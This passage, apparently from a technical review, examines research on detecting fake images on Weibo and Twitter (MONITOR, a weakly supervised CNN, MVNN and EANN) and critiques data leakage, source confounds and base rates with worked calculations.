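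On MediaEval, adding image features raised the random forest's accuracy by 21.5 percentage points, to 96.2 percent, but raised that of the other three algorithms by only 5 to 8 points. If a forest with text and user features and a forest with image features made independent errors, at least one of them would be right on about 91 percent of the tweets. Even choosing the correct answer every time they disagreed would therefore give an accuracy below 96.2 percent. A forest that receives all the features can find combinations that neither separate forest can, so the result is possible, but such a large improvement in only one algorithm needs an explanation.

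The forest's image results are also identical for the two collections, including precision and recall, so one row is probably a copying error.

### Did MONITOR's test keep events apart?

Azri and colleagues write that they kept MediaEval's own split, which puts different events in the training and test sets. They describe the 2016 edition, with 35 test events, but their counts of 1,217 real and 717 fake test tweets match the 2015 edition without its two fake videos. They also mention five-fold cross-validation, but don't make clear whether the published scores came from that or from MediaEval's split.

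The scores contain a clue, because accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of fakes in a test set:

share of fakes = (1 − accuracy) / (1 − recall + recall × (1 − precision) / precision)

The random forest with all the features has an accuracy of 0.962, precision of 0.965 and recall of 0.966, which together imply that 55 percent of the tweets it was tested on were fake. The paper's other two MediaEval results imply 53 and 54 percent. Fakes make up only 37 percent of the official test set, but 55 percent of the training and test sets combined. This suggests that the team pooled all the tweets before cross-validation, which would put the same events and pictures in both the training and test data.

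Azri and colleagues report in both papers that MONITOR correctly identified a tweet with a false picture of black clouds over New York before Hurricane Sandy. But in the official split, all the Sandy tweets belong to the training data.

There are about 34 tweets for each of the 411 images. If the team did pool the tweets, a classifier could recognise a picture by its BRISQUE, NIQE and PIQE scores and repeat its label without learning anything about image quality. But then the random forest should have done extremely well with image features alone, and it reached only 65.2 percent. Neither kind of split accounts for all the published figures, so the 96.2 percent is unreliable evidence of performance on a new event.

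The researchers split FakeNewsNet at random. Its 56,369 tweets cover 5,153 stories, an average of 11 tweets per story, and the test set contains exactly a fifth of the tweets, which is consistent with a split by tweet. The 88.9 percent therefore mostly measures performance on stories that also appeared in the training data.

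## A neural network trained on 0.6 million weakly labelled images

Statistics about a whole event need many pictures, but a journalist may have only one. In their 2016 paper on image credibility, Jin and colleagues trained a CNN that classifies each picture without using the rest of the post. On a test set of Weibo pictures, it was right 77.1 percent of the time, about 10 points better than a classifier that used the text of the posts.

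The main obstacle was that the team had fewer than 15,000 pictures that somebody had checked, far too few to train a network modelled on AlexNet. They therefore collected another 629,236 pictures with weak labels, which are assigned by a rule of thumb without anyone checking the picture.

### Labels from rumour phrases

The rule relies on the words people use when they doubt or correct a story. To find these words, the team analysed posts from the same 146 events that the group used to test its hand-built image statistics:

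1. A program split the posts into words and counted every word, pair of words and sequence of three.
2. It ranked these by how well they separated posts about false events from posts about true ones, using two standard statistics (the chi-squared test and the information gain ratio).
3. People went through the ranking and kept phrases that would fit any event. Some ask for confirmation, such as "is it real?", and others correct a story, such as "false rumour".
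4. From July 2015 to January 2016, a program searched Weibo for these phrases every hour and collected about a million posts.

After removing duplicates, the team had 328,380 images from these posts and labelled all of them fake. For the real class, they took 300,856 images from official news agencies and similar sources.

Many of these labels must be wrong. Someone who asks "Is it real?" has doubts, but the picture may still be genuine. A post that reads "False rumour, the bridge is still standing" might include a current photograph of the bridge, which the rule would label fake. Jin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that posts with such phrases are much more likely than others to be false, but they don't report checking a sample of their own labels.

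### A smaller set with checked labels

The second collection, called the target set, has more reliable labels. Its fake pictures come from Weibo's official rumour-reporting system, where users report suspicious posts and a committee of reputable users judges them. The team collected all the posts the committee judged false between May 2012 and January 2016. The real pictures come from a system that Xinhua uses to detect popular news.

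This gave about 40,000 images. The team removed near-copies with locality-sensitive hashing, which finds similar pictures by giving them the same short code instead of comparing every pair. They also discarded very small and very long pictures, then balanced the classes at 7,308 images each. They trained on 13,154 of the 14,616 images, which leaves 1,462 for the test.

### The network and the weighted loss

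The network shrinks or stretches every picture to 224 × 224 pixels and passes it through five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. In a fully connected layer, each output is a weighted sum of all the outputs of the layer before. The first two such layers then replace negative results with zero:

*Y*ₖ = max(0, *W*ₖ*Y*ₖ₋₁ + *B*ₖ)

Training sets the numbers in *W*ₖ and *B*ₖ. The last layer produces one score for "fake" and one for "real", and a function called softmax turns them into probabilities. If the scores are 2 for "fake" and 1 for "real", the probability of "fake" is e² / (e² + e¹), or 73 percent.

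Ordinary training treats all pictures as equally important. Jin and colleagues gave each picture a weight *wᵢ* and trained the network to maximise

*L* = Σ *wᵢ* × [*yᵢ* ln *pᵢ* + (1 − *yᵢ*) ln(1 − *pᵢ*)]

Here *yᵢ* is 1 for a picture labelled fake and 0 for one labelled real, and *pᵢ* is the network's probability that the picture is fake. A picture labelled fake contributes ln 0.8, or −0.22, to the sum if its probability is 0.8, and −2.30 if its probability is 0.1, so correcting the second error can improve the sum much more. A weight of 0.3 shrinks the −2.30 to −0.69, which reduces that picture's influence on the network.

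### How the weights change

*Boosting for Transfer Learning* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2007) introduced the rule for setting the weights by adapting an older algorithm called AdaBoost. AdaBoost trains a series of classifiers and gives more weight each time to the examples that the previous one got wrong. Dai and colleagues kept this rule for the target data, where a mistake marks a hard case. They reduced the weight of misclassified examples in the auxiliary data, because a mistake there may mean that the example conflicts with the target task.

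In round *t* of *K*, the program takes these steps:

1. It trains the network on both sets with the current weights.
2. It calculates the target error *εₜ*, the share of the target set's total weight that belongs to misclassified images.
3. It multiplies the weight of every misclassified auxiliary image by *β* = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln *n* / *K*)), where *n* is the number of auxiliary images.
4. It divides the weight of every misclassified target image by *βₜ* = *εₜ* / (1 − *εₜ*).

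Correctly classified images keep their weights until the program rescales them all for the next round.

Jin and colleagues found that accuracy settled within five rounds. With *K* = 5 and *n* = 629,236,

*β* = 1 / (1 + √(2 × 13.35 / 5)) = 1 / 3.31 = 0.30

so a misclassified auxiliary image keeps 30 percent of its weight. If the network gets it wrong in each of the first four rounds, it enters the fifth with less than 1 percent. With a target error of 0.2, *βₜ* is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, and a misclassified target image gains fourfold. If all the target images started with equal weights, the misclassified fifth now counts as much as the other four fifths together. The error has to stay below 0.5, because above that the rule would reduce the weight of the target images that the network gets wrong.

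This should help with the photograph of the intact bridge. If the network classifies it as real, its false label soon loses most of its influence. But the rule can't distinguish a wrong label from an unusual example. A fake that looks like an ordinary news picture also loses weight, even though its label is correct, so reweighting can reinforce a pattern the network has already learned.

Jin and colleagues say the weighting ensures that the target set always has the larger influence on training. With equal starting weights, this is true of individual images but not of the sets as a whole, because the auxiliary set is 48 times as large. The target set would start with 2 percent of the total weight. If the network misclassified 30 percent of the auxiliary images and 20 percent of the target images, one round would raise that share only to 4 percent. The team noticed that the auxiliary set might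 overwhelm the target set, so they based the starting weights on the predictions of a fine-tuned network, giving more weight to the auxiliary images it classified correctly. Equal starting weights gave much worse results.

The paper also cites a proof that the training loss converges to zero, but five rounds are too few for the proof to mean much. Dai and colleagues show that the average loss on the auxiliary data exceeds the loss on its best-fitting example by no more than

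√(2 ln *n* / *K*) + ln *n* / *K*

which is 2.31 + 2.67 = 4.98 here. The loss can't exceed 1 in any case. The limit drops below 1 only after about 50 rounds, and training a network on the auxiliary set took the team about three days.

At the end, the networks from different rounds vote on each picture, and those with a lower target error get more weight. An error of 0.2 gives a weight of ln 4, or 1.39, and an error of 0.3 gives 0.85. Dai and colleagues count only votes from the second half of the rounds. The formula in the 2016 paper sums over images instead of rounds, presumably a misprint, so it's unclear which networks voted.

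### Results on 1,462 pictures

Jin and colleagues compared the full method with seven simpler ones. The number of correct answers is the accuracy multiplied by the size of the test set.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct out of 1,462 | Fakes caught | Real pictures passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 text features | 67.2% | 982 | 64.9% | 69.5% |
| Visual words | 68.5% | 1,001 | 69.1% | 67.9% |
| CNN trained on the auxiliary set alone | 66.0% | 965 | 65.3% | 66.7% |
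| Simple classifier on ImageNet features | 71.9% | 1,051 | 69.9% | 73.9% |
| Simple classifier on auxiliary-set features | 74.1% | 1,083 | 73.3% | 74.9% |
| ImageNet CNN, fine-tuned | 74.5% | 1,089 | 72.3% | 76.7% |
| Auxiliary-set CNN, fine-tuned | 75.5% | 1,104 | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| Full method with reweighting | 77.1% | 1,127 | 75.0% | 79.2% |

The CNNs that learned from checked labels all beat the text features and the visual words. The benefit of the 0.6 million extra pictures was much smaller. Fine-tuning from the auxiliary set instead of ImageNet led to 15 more correct classifications. If the two networks disagreed on 15 percent of the test pictures, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. The full method classified 38 more pictures correctly than the fine-tuned ImageNet network, and on the same assumption a gap at least that large would arise by chance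 about one time in a hundred.

Reweighting gave 23 more correct answers than fine-tuning from the auxiliary set, but some of these may come from the vote, since several networks voting together usually do better than one even without reweighting. The paper doesn't compare the full method with a vote among several ordinary fine-tuned networks, which would be a fairer test.

Fine-tuning may not have improved the auxiliary-set network. In a separate comparison, a simple classifier on features from the network's seventh layer reached 75.5 percent, the same as fine-tuning. The 74.1 percent in the table is for features from the sixth layer.

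Half the test pictures are fake. If only 15 percent of 1,000 pictures were fake, as in the sample of popular Sandy tweets, the full method would catch about 112 of the 150 fakes. It would also flag about 177 of the 850 genuine pictures, so about six in ten of its warnings would be wrong.

### Are false pictures more striking?

The network was meant to exploit the fact that false pictures tend to be more eye-catching than real ones, which Jin and colleagues illustrate with images of the MH370 disappearance. Shocking pictures help a rumour spread, and someone who invents a story can choose any picture, unlike an eyewitness, who is limited to what was there.

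The team looked at 15 of the correctly classified fakes with the highest scores to see what the network had learned. Most showed disturbing events such as accidents, injuries, abuse and conflict, and the team describes them as striking and likely to provoke negative emotions. The genuine pictures that the network most confidently classified as fake were also striking, so it would probably misclassify a genuine photograph of a bombing. The team suggests combining the picture with other information to reduce such errors.

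This is weak evidence for the hypothesis, because the team chose the pictures by their scores and nobody rated a random sample of real and false pictures without knowing the labels. Cao and colleagues later illustrated the same claim with pairs of pictures from fires, earthquakes and road collapses. The pairs at least compare events of the same type, but they are also chosen examples. *Anger makes fake news viral online* (2020) found more anger in 22,479 false news posts on Weibo than in 10,000 true ones, but measured it in the text.

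The auxiliary set can't settle the question either, although its fakes also look eye-catching. People ask "is it real?" about a six-headed snake, but hardly ever about a photograph of a press conference. Searching for that phrase therefore collects striking pictures, whether true or false. A network trained on them would learn to associate striking pictures with falsehood even if the two were unrelated among posts in general.

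### Unseen events

Jin and colleagues expected the network to work on unseen events because the patterns it had learned seemed to depend less on particular objects. They didn't test this, since their training and test sets had different images but could include the same events. Qi and colleagues later tested an image model on Weibo data using separate events for training and testing.

The target set contains thousands of different fakes from almost four years, which makes it far more varied than the Sandy collections. The network can't have reached 77 percent by memorising a few pictures, and a rule learned from so many stories is more likely to work on a new one.

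The link between striking pictures and false posts may change from one event to the next. In the first weeks after MH370 disappeared, searchers had found no wreckage, so a dramatic picture of the wreck was bound to be false. After a crash in a city, bystanders post equally dramatic pictures that are genuine. A test on events absent from the training data would have to include both kinds of event, with separate results for each.

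Some test pictures may also have been in the auxiliary set. The auxiliary and target sets both cover July 2015 to January 2016, and a picture that users doubted in those months could later have been judged false by Weibo's committee. The paper reports removing duplicates within each set but not between them. The shared months are 7 of the 45 that the target set covers, so if the test pictures were spread evenly, at most about 16 percent of them could be in both sets. This might raise accuracy by a few points but could not account for most of it.

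### Truth or source?

The fakes and the real pictures also come from different sources, which is a more serious problem. In the target set, every fake passed through Weibo's rumour-reporting system and every real picture came through Xinhua. The auxiliary set has the same division between ordinary users and official agencies. A network could therefore do well on the test by distinguishing professional news photographs from users' snapshots and screenshots, without learning anything about whether an image is fake.

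The network reached 66 percent after training on the auxiliary set alone, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the weak labels are relevant to their task. But a difference in source that both sets share would produce the same result. Reweighting doesn't help, because it favours the auxiliary images that fit the target set, including any that fit because of their source.

Neural networks are very good at recognising where a picture comes from. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained one to tell which of three large web collections a picture belonged to. It was right 84.7 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, attribute much of this ability to the original size of the pictures. Resizing every picture to the same dimensions leaves faint traces of its original size, and networks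 could use these traces even on computer-generated patterns with no recognisable content. Shrinking all the Weibo pictures to 224 × 224 pixels therefore may not hide their source.

The strength of such traces in the Weibo data depends on where the real pictures were published. Descriptions of a later collection from the same two sources differ on this point. Qi and colleagues describe the true posts as Weibo posts that Xinhua had verified. *Enhancing Multimodal Misinformation Detection by Replaying the Whole Story* (2025), which uses that collection as a benchmark, says they come from Xinhua's website. If all the pictures passed through Weibo, its processing would have made them more alike, though professional and amateur pictures would still differ in subject and composition.

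A post's topic alone is a useful clue to its label. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) counts true and false posts by topic in a closely related Weibo collection. It lists 2,372 false and 1,443 true posts about society, and 508 false and 1,120 true posts about entertainment. A rule that gave every post the more common label for its topic would be right 64 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always answering "false". The 64 percent is close to the 67 percent that text features reached in the 2016 test, although the two collections are not identical.

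Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021) found a similar effect in news articles in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*. A language model classified 96.9 percent of articles correctly with a random split, but only 80.4 percent when the training and test articles came from different news sites. The same experiment is impossible with the Weibo pictures because each label has a single source, so holding out Xinhua would remove all the real pictures.

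Separating truth from source requires pictures that break the link between them, such as genuine photographs by ordinary users that fact-checkers have confirmed. The existing network could classify these without any new training. Its results on the original test suggest what to expect:

| New test pictures | Share flagged as fake if the network responds only to truth | Share flagged as fake if it responds only to source |
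|---|---|---|
| Genuine, from ordinary users | About 21% | About 75% |
| False, from news agencies | About 75% | About 21% |

Results in between would suggest a mixture. The first row matters more, because agencies publish few false pictures and newsrooms are looking for genuine eyewitness photographs. The new pictures should also come from the same events as the Xinhua ones. Otherwise a high share of false alarms might only mean that ordinary users post more pictures of accidents.

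The researchers would also have to match the size and compression of the pictures. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) show why in *Fake or JPEG?*, a study of detectors of AI-generated images. In a popular training collection, the real pictures were JPEG files of many sizes and the generated ones were uncompressed files of a few fixed sizes. One detector trained on it classified 80 percent of a set of uncompressed real photographs as real, and 100 percent of them after heavy JPEG compression. When the team removed the differences in size and compression from the training data, accuracy on images from unfamiliar generators rose by more than 11 percentage points.

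Later Weibo collections reduce the problem. *MDFEND* (2022) introduced Weibo21, whose 4,640 true posts come from NewsVerify, a platform that finds and checks suspicious posts. Both the true and the false posts had therefore raised doubts, so comparing them is fairer than comparing official news with reported rumours. *How Do Social Bots Participate in Misinformation Spread?* (2024) takes the names of people, places and other things from false posts and searches for true posts that mention them. Of the true posts, 8,317 come from verified news accounts and 8,099 from topics trending on Weibo. This makes the true and false posts more similar in subject, but a classifier trained on the posts from news accounts could still learn to recognise a news account.

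## Combining compression traces with image content: the MVNN model

The 2016 network resized every picture to 224 × 224 pixels, which keeps most of what a picture shows but damages the traces left by earlier saving and uploading. Qi and colleagues' 2019 model, the Multi-domain Visual Neural Network (MVNN), used both the content and the traces. It classified 84.6 percent of Weibo pictures correctly, compared with 75.4 percent for a fine-tuned VGG network, in a test meant to keep any event from appearing in both the training and test data.

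Compression traces should help detect old photographs reused for a new story, and image content should help detect pictures chosen or made to attract attention.

Four false posts from the paper illustrate the difference. Two used pictures that do not look suspicious but showed signs of heavy recompression. One accompanied a story about a lost child, and the other a claim that juice gives children leukaemia. The remaining two pictures had few such signs but dubious content. One was a mock-up of a huge snake. The other showed the South Korean president Lee Myung-bak on his knees, supposedly apologising for a sexual assault on a child, when he was praying. MVNN recognised all four as fake-news images, while each half of the model on its own missed two of them.

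### The frequency branch

Pixels record the brightness and colour at each point of a picture. The frequency domain describes the same picture by how strongly its brightness varies at different scales, from broad gradients to fine detail. MVNN's frequency branch works in four steps:

1. It divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, as JPEG does, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each. This expresses the block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, ranging from flat grey to a fine checkerboard. The strength of each pattern is called a coefficient.
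2. For each pattern, it counts how often each coefficient value occurs across all the blocks. A picture of 720 × 480 pixels has 5,400 blocks, so each of the 64 resulting histograms covers 5,400 values.
3. It applies a Fourier transform to each histogram, which measures how strongly the counts repeat at regular intervals, and samples the result to get a list of 250 numbers.
4. The same small CNN processes all 64 lists. The branch then joins the outputs into one description of the picture.

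Repetition in the histograms matters because JPEG rounds the coefficients each time somebody saves a picture. Suppose the first save rounds a coefficient to a multiple of 5, and the second rounds it to a multiple of 3:

| After the first save | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the second save | 0 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 21 | 24 | 30 |

The values 3, 12, 18 and 27 never occur, and the same gaps repeat every 15. A picture saved only once, with values rounded to multiples of 3, would have no such gaps. In real files, small errors from rounding the pixels partly fill the gaps, but regular dips remain. The Fourier transform turns these dips into a peak that a CNN can easily detect.

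Because the same CNN processes all 64 lists, it only has to learn once what such a peak looks like. Earlier forensic methods often used only some of the patterns (MediaEval's rounding-step feature covered six), but Qi and colleagues found that all 64 helped.

If both saves in the example round to multiples of 5, the second changes nothing and leaves no gaps. A second upload to a platform that always uses the same settings may therefore add little to the histograms, unless somebody has cropped or resized the picture in between. Resizing, however, blurs the traces of earlier saves. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that platform compression partly hides the original traces, and say this is why their frequency features for true and false pictures overlap so much.

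The histograms also discard the position of each block. If a pasted shark covers 5 percent of a picture, 95 percent of the values come from the background. The branch is therefore better suited to detecting how many times people have saved a whole picture than to finding a small insertion.

### The pixel branch

The other branch is a CNN with four blocks of layers, which progress from detecting lines and colours to detecting textures and objects. An ordinary CNN classifies a picture from its last layer, where some of the simpler information has been lost. Qi and colleagues suspected that this information matters, because earlier research had linked a picture's emotional effect to both its simple and its complex properties. Their network therefore takes a separate description from each block.

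A gated recurrent unit (GRU) then relates the four descriptions to one another. GRUs are networks for sequences, such as the words in a sentence, and here the sequence runs from lines to objects. The GRU keeps a running summary and updates each number in it by the rule

*hₜ* = (1 − *zₜ*) × *hₜ₋₁* + *zₜ* × *cₜ*

where *hₜ₋₁* is the old value, *cₜ* is a proposed new one and *zₜ* is a number between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from the input. If the old value is 0.8, the proposed one is −0.4 and *zₜ* is 0.25, the result is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. A second gate controls how much of the old summary goes into the proposed value.

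MVNN uses a bidirectional GRU, in which one GRU runs from lines to objects and the other from objects to lines. A patch of orange might come from flames or a sunset, and the second GRU lets information about a burning building affect how the network represents the colour.

### Weighing the evidence

The model now has five descriptions of the picture: one from the frequency branch and four from the pixel branch. An attention mechanism gives each description *lᵢ* a score,

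*sᵢ* = *v*ᵀ tanh(*W lᵢ* + *b*)

where training sets the numbers in *v*, *W* and *b*. The softmax function turns the five scores into weights that add up to 1, and the model combines the descriptions in those proportions before it classifies the picture.

If the frequency description of the lost-child picture scores 2 and the four pixel descriptions score 1 each, the frequency description gets a weight of e² / (e² + 4e), or 40 percent. If it scores 0 for the snake picture and the pixel descriptions still score 1 each, its weight falls to 8 percent. The model can therefore adjust the balance between compression and content for each picture.

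### 9,528 posts in 200 clusters

Qi and colleagues trained and tested MVNN on a collection that Jin and colleagues released in 2017. It contains 4,749 fake and 4,779 real posts from May 2012 to January 2016, each with one picture. Jin and colleagues had removed duplicate and very small images. The collection is still a common benchmark. Shen, Qin and colleagues list it among existing datasets in *Rethinking Multimodal Fake News Detection in the Generative AI Era* (2026), and *When Local Semantics Disagree* (2026) reports 95.1 percent accuracy on it for a model that uses both text and pictures.

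The posts have no event labels, so Qi and colleagues sorted them into 200 clusters with the K-means algorithm. K-means starts with 200 provisional centres, assigns each post to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its posts and repeats until the assignments stop changing. The team then split the clusters into training, validation and test data in a ratio of about 7:1:2, so that the three sets had no event in common. They don't explain how they represented the posts as numbers, but they presumably used the text.

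This makes the test stricter than a random split, but it can't guarantee that every event is new, because K-means produces 200 clusters however many events the collection covers. Merging several events into one cluster does no harm, since they all end up on the same side of the split. But if an event is divided between clusters, its posts can appear in both the training and test data. For example, one rumour about MH370 might describe wreckage in the sea, and another might claim that the passengers' phones were still ringing. The two posts share few words, so K-means could put them in different clusters.

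A reused photograph could also appear in both the training and test sets, since captions about two different disasters would probably fall into separate clusters and the duplicate search might miss a cropped copy. One check for both problems, which the paper does not report, is to take a sample of test posts, find the most similar training posts and pictures for each, and count how many concern the same event.

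### Results from the picture alone

The first row of this table is calculated from the published precision and recall, which imply that about 44.5 percent of the test pictures were fake.

| Method | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "real" | 55.5% | – | 0% |
| Forensic features from MediaEval | 65.0% | 61.2% | 57.9% |
| Pretrained VGG | 72.1% | 66.9% | 73.8% |
| Autoencoder | 73.4% | 68.5% | 74.4% |
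| Fine-tuned VGG | 75.4% | 74.0% | 68.9% |
| MVNN without the pixel branch | 73.7% | 69.8% | 71.7% |
| MVNN without the frequency branch | 79.4% | 79.2% | 72.8% |
| MVNN | 84.6% | 80.9% | 85.7% |

The autoencoder is a network that first learns, without labels, to compress pictures into a short description and reconstruct them.

Adding the frequency branch to the pixel branch raised recall by 13 points but precision by less than 2. On a test set of about 1,900 pictures, that means the combined model caught roughly 110 more fakes and wrongly flagged about 10 more real pictures. This fits the idea that some fakes look ordinary but carry traces of heavy compression.

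The smaller design choices are harder to judge. Accuracy fell to 82.7 percent when the descriptions were simply joined instead of combined with the attention mechanism, and to 82.8 percent when the GRUs were removed. Each change meant about 35 more misclassified pictures. The test set probably contains only about 40 of the 200 clusters, so choosing different clusters might change the result by as much.

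MVNN's lead of about 175 pictures over fine-tuned VGG is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it may come from training. Qi and colleagues used data augmentation (adding altered copies of the training pictures) for the pixel branch but don't mention using it for VGG.

### Adding the text

The team also tested MVNN's features in three models that combine a post's text with its picture. attRNN uses the text to weight the picture features. EANN is trained to remove features specific to one event. MVAE learns a joint description from which it can reconstruct both the text and the picture features.

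| Picture features | attRNN | EANN | MVAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensic features | 73.5% | 78.0% | 77.7% |
| Pretrained VGG | 82.1% | 82.1% | 81.3% |
| Autoencoder | 81.6% | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Fine-tuned VGG | 84.9% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| MVNN | 90.1% | 89.7% | 89.1% |

Replacing fine-tuned VGG with MVNN raised accuracy by 5.2 to 5.9 points. With MVNN's features, the choice of combining model changed accuracy by only 1 point.

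The gap of about 5 points between these results and the 84.6 percent for pictures alone does not reliably show how much text adds, because the two experiments must have used different test posts. Precision and recall imply that 53 percent of the posts in this second test were fake, compared with 44.5 percent in the first. Qi and colleagues describe only one split, so it is unclear whether the other also kept training and test events separate. If they reused networks trained for the first experiment, some pictures in the second test could have been in the training data.

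The table also has no row for text alone. *Improving Fake News Detection by Using an Entity-enhanced Framework* (Qi, Cao and colleagues, 2021) later tested text alone on a new cluster split of the same collection, and BERT, a pretrained language model, was right 83.0 percent of the time. The paper also reports that in more than 20 percent of the collection's fakes, writing inside the picture contains the whole false story. MVNN can't read that writing, though it may learn that pictures full of text are often fake.

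### Old pictures and popular pictures

A compression trace is evidence that a picture has circulated, but a popular genuine picture picks up the same damage. The trace should therefore be most useful in the first minutes of an event, before genuine pictures have had much time to spread. This is an advantage over the Weibo image statistics, which need many posts. But a false post may use a file without these traces, such as an old photograph from a news agency's archive or a newly altered or generated picture.

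Qi and colleagues infer from compression that the lost-child and juice pictures are probably outdated, but they don't trace either picture to an earlier source. They measure the variance of the coefficients for each of the 64 patterns and treat a larger variance as a sign of heavier recompression. But variance also depends on what a picture shows. A photo of a brick wall has more varied coefficients for the fine patterns than a photo of a clear sky, whatever has happened to the file.

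As in the 2016 data, the fake and true posts come from different sources. The frequency branch could be especially prone to learning that difference, because news organisations usually upload their own original files, while ordinary users often pass on copies.

MVNN's Weibo test also understates how often its warnings would be wrong in use, because the test had nearly equal numbers of true and false posts. For their 2021 paper, Qi and colleagues collected nine months of posts from a working detection system and found 217 fakes and 3,353 true posts. At the rates from the Weibo test, MVNN would catch about 186 of these fakes and wrongly flag about 540 of the true posts, so about three in four warnings would be wrong. The actual share might be higher, because somebody had already found the true posts in that system suspicious.

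### Tests on other data

The False News Detection Competition of 2019 had a track in which competitors received only pictures. *False News Detection on Social Media* (Cao, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) describes the track's data, which consists of 34,096 training pictures and 3,957 test pictures from Weibo. The organisers found candidate true posts by searching for phrases such as "is it real?", checked them by hand against online sources, and chose ones about the same or similar events as the false posts. This reduces the problem of true and false posts coming from different sources, since the true posts no longer come from a list of stories that Xinhua had verified.

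The organisers, who included Qi and Cao, published results for three methods as a starting point for competitors:

| Method | Accuracy on the competition data | Accuracy on the 2017 collection |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained VGG | 72.8% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuned VGG | 75.9% | 75.4% |
| MVNN | 80.5% | 84.6% |

MVNN still did best, but its lead over fine-tuned VGG fell from 9.2 points to 4.6, even though it had about five times as many training pictures. This may be because true and false pictures from similar sources differ less in their compression. The organisers didn't test the frequency branch separately, so we can't confirm this from the figures, and they warn that they hadn't searched for the best settings. They also don't mention keeping the events in the training data separate from those in the test data. Competitors could consult 37,877 published refutations of false stories, so even a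 very high score on this track would not have proved that the picture alone was enough.

In *Multimodal Fusion with Co-Attention Networks for Fake News Detection*, Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2021) tested frequency features independently. They computed the same 64 lists of 250 numbers but processed them with a different CNN. On the 2017 Weibo collection, a classifier using only these features was 71.7 percent accurate, close to the 73.7 percent for MVNN's frequency branch. On MediaEval's tweets, accuracy was 66.5 percent, where always answering "fake" would have scored about 57. That result is only weak evidence that the traces help on Twitter, because the test set has at most 130 different pictures, which gives a margin of error of about 8 points. Qi and colleagues had not tried MVNN on the Twitter collection because it has fewer than 500 distinct images, too few to train the model.

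The Weibo results also show how much a score depends on the test. Fine-tuned VGG reached 85.7 percent in the experiment by Wu and colleagues, who used the collection's own split. The same type of network had reached 75.4 and 73.0 percent in the two cluster splits by Qi and colleagues. Wu and colleagues don't say whether their split separates events, and they may also have trained the network better. The difference between experiments is larger than MVNN's lead over VGG within one experiment.

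Some later papers repeat MVNN's 2019 scores beside those of newer models. *Multimodal Fake News Detection via CLIP-Guided Learning* (2022) lists the same accuracy, precision, recall and F1 for MVNN as the 2019 paper, to the third decimal, and describes it as a model that uses text. The copied scores are comparable with the others only if all the models were tested on the same posts.

The value of compression traces also depends on where a picture was published. The 2021 paper by Qi and colleagues included 5,669 English articles. The false ones came from unreliable news sites and the true ones from outlets such as the New York Times. Both kinds of site publish high-quality pictures, and the researchers found image quality less useful for these articles than for Weibo posts. Recognising the people, places and objects in the articles' pictures helped more.

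## Training a model to ignore the event: EANN

A classifier trained on a few events can score well on them by using cues that are useless elsewhere, such as the name of a storm. *EANN* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2018) tried to remove such cues during training. Its Event Adversarial Neural Network learns to separate fake posts from true ones using both text and pictures. Meanwhile, a second network learns to predict which event each post is about, and training penalises the first network for any information that helps the second. On new events, this raised accuracy from 64.8 to 71.5 percent on Twitter and from 79.5 to 82.7 percent on Weibo.

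### The three parts and the combined objective

EANN's feature extractor turns each post into 64 numbers, 32 for the text and 32 for the picture. For the text, it uses a CNN whose filters slide over one to four words at a time. For the picture, it uses a pretrained VGG network, which the team left unchanged, followed by one new layer that reduces its output to 32 numbers.

Two other networks receive the 64 numbers. The fake-news classifier estimates the probability that the post is fake. The event discriminator estimates the probability that the post belongs to each event in the training data. The discriminator is needed only during training, to influence the extractor.

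The classifier's loss, *L*(fake), measures errors in the same way as for the 2016 Weibo network, but gives every post equal weight. The discriminator's loss depends on *q*, the probability it gives to the correct event:

*L*(event) = −average of ln *q*

If *q* is 0.9, the post adds 0.11 to the average. If there are ten events and the discriminator has no idea which is right, *q* is 0.1 and the post adds 2.30. The combined objective is

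*L* = *L*(fake) − *λ* × *L*(event)

The extractor and the classifier minimise *L*, while the discriminator maximises it. The extractor therefore does best with features that reveal the label but not the event. The number *λ* controls the balance between these two aims, and Wang and colleagues set it to 1 without trying other values.

### Gradient reversal

To train a neural network, a program calculates how the loss would change if each number in the network rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and the program moves each number in the direction that lowers the loss. EANN has a gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator. The layer passes the 64 numbers on unchanged but multiplies the gradient coming back from the discriminator by −*λ*. As a result, the discriminator gets better at recognising events while the extractor changes in ways that make this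 harder.

Each number *w* in the extractor follows the rule

*w* ← *w* − *η* × [∂*L*(fake)/∂*w* − *λ* × ∂*L*(event)/∂*w*]

where *η* is the size of the step.

Suppose the training data has 100 posts about a storm and 100 about a bombing, and half of each are fake. Sharks appear in 40 of the fake storm posts and nowhere else, so any post with a shark is both fake and about the storm. In each event, 30 of the 50 fake posts and 10 of the 50 true posts are written in capitals. A post in capitals is therefore fake 75 percent of the time, but it is equally likely to be about either event.

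Let *w* be how strongly the extractor passes on each cue, starting at 0.50, with *η* = 0.1 and *λ* = 1. The gradients here are invented:

| Cue | Gradient of *L*(fake) | Gradient of *L*(event) | Combined gradient | New *w* | New *w* without the discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shark | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Capitals | −0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

A negative gradient means that strengthening the cue would lower the loss. Both cues help the classifier, so without the discriminator both would get stronger. The shark helps the discriminator even more, so gradient reversal weakens it. After many steps, the classifier depends mostly on capitals, which may also indicate fake posts about an eclipse. The shark cue weakens only if *λ* is large enough. With a *λ* of 0.2, its combined gradient would be −0.1 and it would get stronger.

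Removing a cue can also make detection worse. The same fake shark picture reappeared after several later hurricanes, and a classifier that had kept the shark cue would have had an advantage in detecting it.

### Results on new events

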